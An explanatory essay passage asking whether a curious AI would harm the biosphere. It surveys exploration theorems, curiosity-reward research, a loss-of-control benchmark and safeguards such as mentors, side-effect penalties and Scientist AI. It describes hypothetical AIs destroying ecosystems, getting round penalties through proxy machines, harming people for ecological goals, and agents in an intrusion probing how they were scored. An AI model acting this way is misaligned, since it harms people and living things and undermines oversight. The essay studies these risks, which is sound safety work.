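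The agent that left its ground intact gives some reason for hope, because it preserved what it could not restore. But a capable AI would probably be more like the flyer. It would not need soil or air, and it could undo most changes that affected its own movements, though it could not undo the extinction of a species.

### An agent that has to try everything

The theorem that Cohen and colleagues published in 2020 applies to any event, so it seems to cover the destruction of the biosphere. It concerns agents that collect a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The *value* of an agent's way of acting is the discounted reward it can expect from then on, scaled so that 1 means full reward for ever. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

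$$V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as time goes on. Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has done and observed so far, $V^{\pi}$ is the value of acting as it does, and $V^*$ is the value of acting in the best way possible from its present position. In the end, the agent must do as well as anyone could in its place. An agent that has fallen down a well satisfies this if it does as well as anyone can at the bottom of a well.

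Cohen and colleagues prove that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An *event* is a set of complete histories of what the agent does and observes. It is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of limited length would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it becomes inaccessible. The theorem assumes "No Heaven", which means that the value available in the real environment never approaches 1, so the agent cannot get nearly full reward for ever.

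The proof uses a lemma that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent can always press a certain button, but presses it nine times and never again. Its experience then fits both the real world and a world that is identical except that the tenth press brings full reward for ever. A computer could simulate that second world, so the agent's guarantee covers it. The best policy there is to press the button, which has a value of 1, but the value of the agent's own policy stays below 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to any number of presses and to any plan that a computer could carry out, so the agent must never stop trying a plan if the situation for it keeps recurring.

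If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing the event, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and less than 1 per cent after 500, and it falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never found out, and he worried about what he might be missing. An agent with this guarantee would have to jump. Cohen and colleagues tested Inq and two other agents, each with this guarantee or a slightly weaker one, in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a permanent trap. The agents explored until they fell into traps.

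To apply the theorem to the biosphere, we have to describe the biosphere's destruction in terms of the agent's history. Cohen and colleagues show how to do this for the agent's own destruction, by taking all the histories that would convince a human reader that the agent was gone. We could likewise take all the histories that would convince an ecologist that the biosphere was gone. But whether this event happens depends on what the agent's sensors record, which may not match what happens to living things. The event might happen while every forest was still standing, if the agent blinded its sensors and fed them pictures of a desert, and it might not happen if the forests died where the agent had no sensors.

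The biosphere could also survive because its destruction became inaccessible. People might lock the agent up, or the agent might leave for another star and never be able to return. It might also destroy itself first, since the theorem applies to that event too and does not determine which comes first. The theorem applies equally to welcome events, so an agent that keeps having a real chance to plant a billion trees will eventually plant them. It therefore gives no reason to expect destruction in particular, except that destroying the biosphere is permanent, while a planted forest can burn down later.

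The guarantee itself is the most important restriction. An agent can be very capable without it. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker, lacks it and may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns each possibility a probability of one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent first tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try would then be worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again.

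A purely curious agent does not have to meet that guarantee either. An agent that seeks information gain has no reason to repeat a plan once it can predict the result, and the proof does not require it to. This is only partly reassuring, because Inq explores the same way as an information-gain agent whenever it explores, and it still fell into the traps. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier state, so every mistake can be repaired. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and propose a different kind of agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

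## Whether an AI could be given a curiosity that spares its surroundings

Designers might stop a curious AI from damaging its surroundings in several ways, such as leaving exploration to a mentor. All these methods assume that designers can decide whether an AI is curious and what it is curious about. Nobody can yet do this reliably with the most capable systems.

### Learning without a love of knowledge

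Almost any capable AI will want information as a means to its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, but they deny that the AI would therefore want knowledge for its own sake. It could instead estimate how useful each piece of information would be and gather whatever was worth the effort.

One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a surprise, such as the treasure a person might find by digging up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could notice that information sometimes proves useful in unforeseen ways, and adopt a policy for when to investigate. It might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, look into discoloured soil only when that took little effort, and adjust the policy based on the results. They expect this to work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science.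 People were satisfied for centuries with the idea that an angry god throws lightning, and many students find the physics of lightning dull.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI without a love of knowledge would give itself one. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It might correctly predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but it would refuse because it would also predict spending resources on something other than cubes. They compare the change to a pill that makes a driver delight in opening car doors, which would not help the driver buy groceries.

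The same reasoning suggests that an AI whose final goal was already to learn would refuse to give that goal up. Yudkowsky and Soares still think that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation of usefulness. Both can be true because an AI can have an urge to explore without valuing the urge. If it explores only out of a habit left by training, and its real goals lie elsewhere, it has a reason to drop the habit when a calculation works better. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Their argument is about what to expect if nobody intervenes, so it does not rule out a designer installing curiosity on purpose.

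Whether an AI wants variety for its own sake makes a large difference to what it does in the long run. In another of their examples, an AI wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake as often as it can. It takes a million years and uses a whole galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then turns all the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake.

A small calculation shows how little variety such an AI needs. Suppose it will eat 10,000 cakes, the tastiness of recipes is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it has to decide in advance how many recipes, $k$, to try before settling on the best. Its expected total is

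$$\frac{k}{2} + (10{,}000 - k)\,\frac{k}{k+1}$$

which is highest at about $k = 140$. The remaining 9,860 cakes are all the same. If the AI will eat a million cakes, it should try only about 1,400 recipes, so the share of its future that it spends on variety falls from 1.4 per cent to 0.14. An AI that explored planets only to find the best design for something else would behave in the same way. It might look like a lover of diverse environments for a long time, and then make everything uniform.

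### Rewarding curiosity and getting something else

Even if a designer wants an AI to have curiosity as a final goal, Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows how to give it that goal, because many different goals can earn an AI the same rewards during training. He imagines an AI that is rewarded for every action that looks curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons, and passes every test of curiosity.

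The goal behind this behaviour might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. A powerful enough AI with that goal might destroy the solar system, because it is easy to know everything about an empty one. If the AI were curious only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children, because new people would complicate what it is trying to understand. If it valued mathematical complexity, it might replace people with random noise. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a similarly dull solution that satisfies them better than the world does, and the hidden-seed device shows that this is true of compression progress.

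His argument shows that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of the goal behind it. It gives no estimate of how often training goes wrong, and it applies to every goal, not only to curiosity. Alexander adds two reasons why curiosity would be a particularly awkward choice. A purely curious AI is of little use for office work, so its developers would get less practice with weaker versions before they built a powerful one. And the owner of an obedient AI can order it to be curious and later order it to stop, while the owner of an AI that is only curious has no such second chance. (He acknowledges that developers haven't yet solved obedience either.)

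### Curiosity in current language models

Most of today's leading AI systems are language models, which generate text a word or part of a word at a time. Some researchers have added curiosity bonuses to the training of these models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, describes two such methods. One, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, from 2025, gives the model a bonus for answers with high *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the words were under the model's own predictions. If the model gave each word a probability of one in eight, the average surprise would be 3 bits and the perplexity would be $2^3 = 8$. The other, CoVo, combines a similar bonus with a reward for consistent reasoning.

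Amayuelas and colleagues accept that bonuses like these can help a model search more widely for answers, but they object that the bonus depends on the model's own output. Similarly, an explorer paid for describing a forest in unusual words could collect the money without entering the forest.

They make a broader complaint about *agents* built from language models, which use tools such as web browsers and command lines to carry out tasks. Such an agent can try many things and read the results, but the model inside it normally stays fixed while it works. They call this sampling, and propose to keep the word "curious" for agents that meet four conditions. Each comes with a test that an experimenter can run without looking inside the system:

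| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions | It states a prediction before it acts, and the experimenter scores the prediction against the result |
| Its predictions improve because of what it observes | Its error on new cases falls by more than that of a similar agent that did not see the observations |
| It acts in order to learn | Given two actions about equally useful for its task, it picks the more informative one, and stops doing so when the experimenter removes the curiosity signal |
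| It keeps what it has learned | Its accuracy survives when the experimenter clears its recent text, but not when the experimenter also wipes its stored memory |

An agent that studies a new material by generating many hypotheses and testing them in arbitrary order is only sampling. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, as in the case of the beetles and the fungus. To be fully curious, it would also have to choose its own subject.

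A few experimental systems come close to a curiosity that spares its surroundings. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment behaves and revises the list as it acts. Prediction error worked best of the several curiosity rewards tested. Rewarding learning progress, which is meant to keep an agent from fixating on unpredictable noise (the "noisy television" problem), did worse because progress was hard to estimate. Another system, AutoDiscovery, searches for hypotheses whose test results most change a language model's beliefs. It works on existing data, so it can pursue surprises without affecting what the data describe.

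Some researchers reply that language models already learn as they work, because their predictions improve as relevant text accumulates in their context. Amayuelas and colleagues agree that this meets part of their definition. But the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and it loses the improvement when the text leaves its context. They cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to choose the actions from which a fixed model would learn most. The method worked only when the agent's actions left the environment unchanged, and few useful experiments on a forest would meet that condition.

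The paper proposes a definition of curiosity, and concludes only that curiosity has not been demonstrated in systems that nobody can inspect. An agent that fails the tests could still collect a great deal of information and do harm in the process.

### Measuring how far models stray

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists curiosity among five motives that could set an AI against its users. It defines curiosity as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. The other four motives are self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).

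A model's curiosity score, from 0 to 1, is the average of its scores on two sets of questions. The first set contains 200 ambiguous requests, and the score is the share for which the model asks for clarification. The second contains 150 multiple-choice items in which the model can explore something unknown by giving up some safety, and the score is the share in which it chooses to explore.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and also ran three of them with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Curiosity scores were generally low, while many models scored around 0.5 or higher for sycophancy and for bias towards AI. When they retrained Qwen3.5-27B to correct every motive on which it scored above 0.3, curiosity was not among them. In the three models tested both ways, reasoning raised the average score over all five motives by 18 to 33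 per cent, but that average does not show how much curiosity itself rose.

The low scores are mildly reassuring, but the measure oddly combines asking questions with taking risks. A careful assistant should often ask what an ambiguous request means. A model that always asked and never took a risk would score 0.5, the same as one that never asked and always took the risk. The second set of questions is more relevant to a biosphere, but a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does as an agent with tools and a task. More capable models have also appeared since.

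Neither set of questions can show whether a model seeks information for its own sake or because the information is useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a real computer intrusion seemed mainly to want to understand how an evaluation scored them. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's picture, since any agent that wants a high score benefits from knowing the scoring rule, even if it does not value knowledge for its own sake.

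### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose, named Mentee, tries to earn a task reward and never explores by itself. When it has enough to learn, it hands control to a mentor, who might be a human, and watches what happens. The design grew out of an earlier one by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which has a simpler rule for calling the mentor. At the start of each run, or episode, the agent calculates the information it expects to gain if the mentor takes over, $\mathrm{IG}$, and hands over control with probability

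$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. At $\eta = 0.1$, an expected gain of 4 bits gives a 40 per cent chance, and a gain of 10 bits or more makes the handover certain.

The agent will need the mentor less and less, because it has only a finite amount to learn. In each episode, it expects to learn at least $p$ times $\mathrm{IG}$. By the rule above, $\mathrm{IG}$ is at least $p/\eta$, so the agent expects to learn at least $p^2/\eta$ bits. Over its whole life it can't expect to learn more than the entropy of its prior, $H$. By the agent's own expectations, therefore,

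$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le \eta H$$

If $H$ is 50 bits and $\eta$ is 0.1, the sum is at most 5, so the agent should expect at most 20 episodes in which the chance of a handover is at least one half.

Mentee decides whether to hand over to the mentor at every step instead of once per episode, and considers what it could learn from turns of different lengths by the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of a handover falls to zero here too, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting.

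They tested Mentee in the grid of traps that had caught the other agents. An agent in a trap lost 30 points per step for ever, while the reward dispenser never gave more than 1 point at a time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. It avoided the traps and scored higher than both the mentor and the three agents that explored for themselves.

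This was a favourable test, because the mentor never made a dangerous mistake and Mentee's hypotheses about mentors included one exactly like it. Cohen and colleagues say that the design makes only the agent's exploration safe, and that Mentee could still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and cause a disaster while pursuing reward. Where a human can recognise danger in time, they would prefer to let the agent act freely and have the human veto dangerous actions. But they point out that people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. For example, a person who would never drain an aquifer by accident might not notice that an AI's forty-step plan would drain it.

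In this design, the mentor's restraint protects the surroundings. Mentee's curiosity, measured by the expected gain in information, determines only how often it asks for help. A mentor who drains wetlands would show Mentee how to drain them. Replacing the task reward with a reward for learning would bring back the danger, because Mentee would then explore on its own whenever the mentor wasn't in charge.

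### Penalties for side effects

A designer could let the agent explore for itself but subtract points for what it spoils. Relative reachability, the measure of how much harder each state has become to reach, is one basis for such a penalty. If $R(x; s)$ is the discount factor raised to the number of steps needed to get from $x$ to $s$, or 0 if there is no way to get there, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\{R(x_0; s) - R(x_a; s),\ 0\}$$

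where $x_a$ is the state after the agent's action, $x_0$ the state if it had done nothing, and $|S|$ the number of states. Because the comparison is with doing nothing, the agent pays no penalty for a fire that lightning would have started anyway.

Suppose a forest has three states: intact, thinned and burnt. The agent can thin or burn it in one step, a thinned forest grows back in 20 steps, and a burnt one never does. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of each state is:

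| State to reach | Agent does nothing | Agent thins the forest | Agent burns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Thinned | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Burnt | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

If the designer multiplies the penalty by 10 and subtracts it from the agent's information gain in bits, thinning the forest lowers the agent's score by 0.6 bits and burning it by 6.6. The agent would then burn the forest if it expected to learn 7 bits from doing so, but not if it expected to learn 5. The forest therefore survives only if the designer has set the weight high enough that the penalty for burning exceeds the most information the agent will ever expect to gain from it.

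Averaging over states can also hide a loss. If only a few of a model's billion states involve a particular orchid, losing the orchid would barely change the average. The designer therefore has to specify which differences matter, which largely means telling the agent what to value. The agent also needs to know what its actions will make unreachable. A newly arrived agent that doesn't know how a forest regrows can't calculate the penalty for thinning it, and might have to thin some of it to find out.

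*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals that it does not pursue. Before each action, the agent works out how well it could achieve each of them afterwards, and the penalty is the average change compared with doing nothing:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

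Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, so if clearing a forest lowers the timber the agent could collect from 8 units to 0 and raises the sunlight it could collect from 2 units to 9, the penalty is $(8 + 7)/2 = 7.5$. This gives the agent a reason not to take over land and energy even when nobody has listed them as worth protecting.

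In small gridworlds, agents with this penalty avoided side effects even when the extra goals were random. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli obtained similar results in a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, where a careless agent destroys the patterns around it. But those patterns, like the forest in the example, are simple compared with anything alive. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent might get around the penalty by building a second machine to do the damage while the agent's own abilities stay the same.

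The penalty also poses a particular problem for curious agents. An agent that learns how rivers work becomes better at damming, diverting and crossing them. Depending on how the designer estimates the agent's abilities, the penalty may treat that improvement as a side effect. A strong penalty could then stop the agent from learning, while a weak one could let it do damage.

### Forbidding irreversible actions

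A simpler limit is to allow an agent only those actions after which it can probably return to its present state, a method Cohen and colleagues mention in their survey of safe exploration. In the earlier example of the four habitats, this ban would rule out the demolition experiment at any discount factor. The agent would study all four habitats and then have nothing more it was allowed to learn. The habitats would survive because of the ban, since the agent's curiosity would still favour demolition.

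A strict ban on irreversible actions forbids too much, since even eating a berry is irreversible. A looser ban requires its designers to decide which losses count, which is the same problem as deciding which states belong in the average. The ban also depends on what "state" means. If it means only the agent's position on a map, the ban allows an agent to burn down a forest, because the agent can still walk back to where it stood.

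Even a perfect ban on permanent change would allow a lot of harm. An agent could cage every wolf in a region for a year and then release them, or cut off a town's electricity for a month to see how people coped. If everything went back to normal afterwards, a measure based on lost options would record little or nothing. Side-effect penalties have the same flaw, because they protect what can happen later and do not count what anyone feels in the meantime.

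### Using human judgements of what is interesting

People who hope that a curious AI would protect life usually have the human sense of "interesting" in mind, and a designer could try to use that sense directly. Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune did so in *OMNI* (2023), a predecessor of the environment-building system OMNI-EPIC. Their method chooses tasks for a learning agent to practise by finding those on which the agent is making progress, then asking a language model which of them are interesting, given what the agent can already do. The language model was trained on a great deal of human writing, so its answers roughly reflect what people find worthwhile.

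OMNI uses a language model mainly to filter out trivial variety. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can make progress by learning to collect two, then three, but most people would see little point in it. In a simple two-dimensional survival game, agents trained on tasks selected by OMNI learned more than agents trained on random tasks or on whichever tasks brought the fastest progress.

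This method is a promising answer to the noisy television and the hidden-seed device, because a model of human interest would probably dismiss both. It does much less to protect living things, because it assesses whether a task is interesting but not what the task does to its surroundings. People are also fascinated by volcanoes, shipwrecks and wars. An AI that shared human interests perfectly might cause a volcanic eruption because it found eruptions interesting, as millions of people do.

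A language model that recognises interesting tasks in a small game may also misjudge situations that no human has written about, and a powerful agent rewarded for the model's approval would have a reason to look for such mistakes. In SENSEI, another system that Amayuelas and colleagues describe, the standard of what is interesting is fixed before the agent starts to explore, which stops it from drifting towards the agent's own preferences but also from improving. Both systems would protect life only as far as the human interests they draw on favour keeping living things intact.

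### A predictor that does not act

The most radical proposal is *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain observations and answer questions but would not act as an agent or have goals of its own in the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would consider several theories at once to avoid becoming overconfident in one.

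Such a system could calculate how much people would learn from burning a forest without wanting the forest to burn. It would have no preferences about the world, so it would not favour either a single biosphere or many environments. People would decide which experiments to carry out, and the biosphere's safety would depend on their decisions.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for AIs that act. Before another AI carried out a plan, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the plan would cause harm, and block it if the probability was too high. A curious agent could then explore fairly freely within those limits. But someone would have to define harm, and a definition that covered only people would let the agent sterilise an uninhabited island.

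Scientist AI is a research proposal, and nobody has shown that a system this capable would stay free of goals. It would also be easy to misuse, since a person could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some aim and connect the answers to a robot. And it would lack much of the appeal of a curious machine, which goes and finds things out. AutoDiscovery suggests that this loss may be partial, because a system can learn a good deal from data that people already hold. Somebody would still have to collect any new data.

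### Making the biosphere a goal in itself

The most direct way to protect the biosphere is to build an AI that values it. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics*, an anonymous 2025 conference submission, calls this idea *Biospheric AI*. Its minimal rule is that AI should not harm the biosphere. The argument for the rule starts from human interests. People depend on the biosphere for air, water and food, so harming it harms them, and AI should not harm people.

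The rule needs a definition of harm, because living things kill one another all the time. In the paper, death is a normal part of the biosphere's cycles, and harm means breaking those cycles or destroying living systems on a scale from which they cannot regenerate. The paper also has a simpler definition of harm, as a reduction in the number of living beings that these systems can support. That definition would be dangerous as an instruction, because bacteria outnumber all other living things by so much that an AI could raise the total by replacing a rainforest with tanks of bacteria.

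The paper acknowledges that an AI devoted to the biosphere might kill people because people damage it. It answers that humans are part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming the whole protects them too. But the paper also allows for the death of individual organisms and describes modern industrial farming as inherently harmful. An AI that strictly followed the paper's rule could refuse to help grow food for eight billion people, and an AI with the more ambitious goal of making the biosphere flourish might try to stop them from growing it.

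Another proposal is to make the AI depend on the biosphere by giving it a body that works only while certain natural cycles keep running and that decomposes at the end of its life. The AI would then have a reason to protect those cycles whatever its final goal was, but that reason would cover only what it needed. An AI that ran on oxygen, for example, would have to keep algae but could do without whales. It would also have a strong reason to redesign itself so that it no longer needed algae.

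*AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* predicts that an AI that seeks knowledge would be gentler than one that optimises, because researchers try to affect the system they study as little as possible. Some do, such as a birdwatcher in a hide, but a biologist may infect young trees to find out what a fungus does. The paper argues more convincingly that a protective AI would need to learn, because people do not understand the biosphere well enough to predict what will damage it. It proposes that AI help close that gap, for example by decoding the calls of sperm whales.

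If an AI wanted the biosphere to survive, its search for information would help protect the biosphere. It would study a lake to avoid poisoning it, and would give up an experiment that threatened to do more damage than the knowledge could prevent. It would calculate how useful each fact was for protecting the lake, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to calculate how useful each fact is for its own goals. It could do this without loving knowledge.
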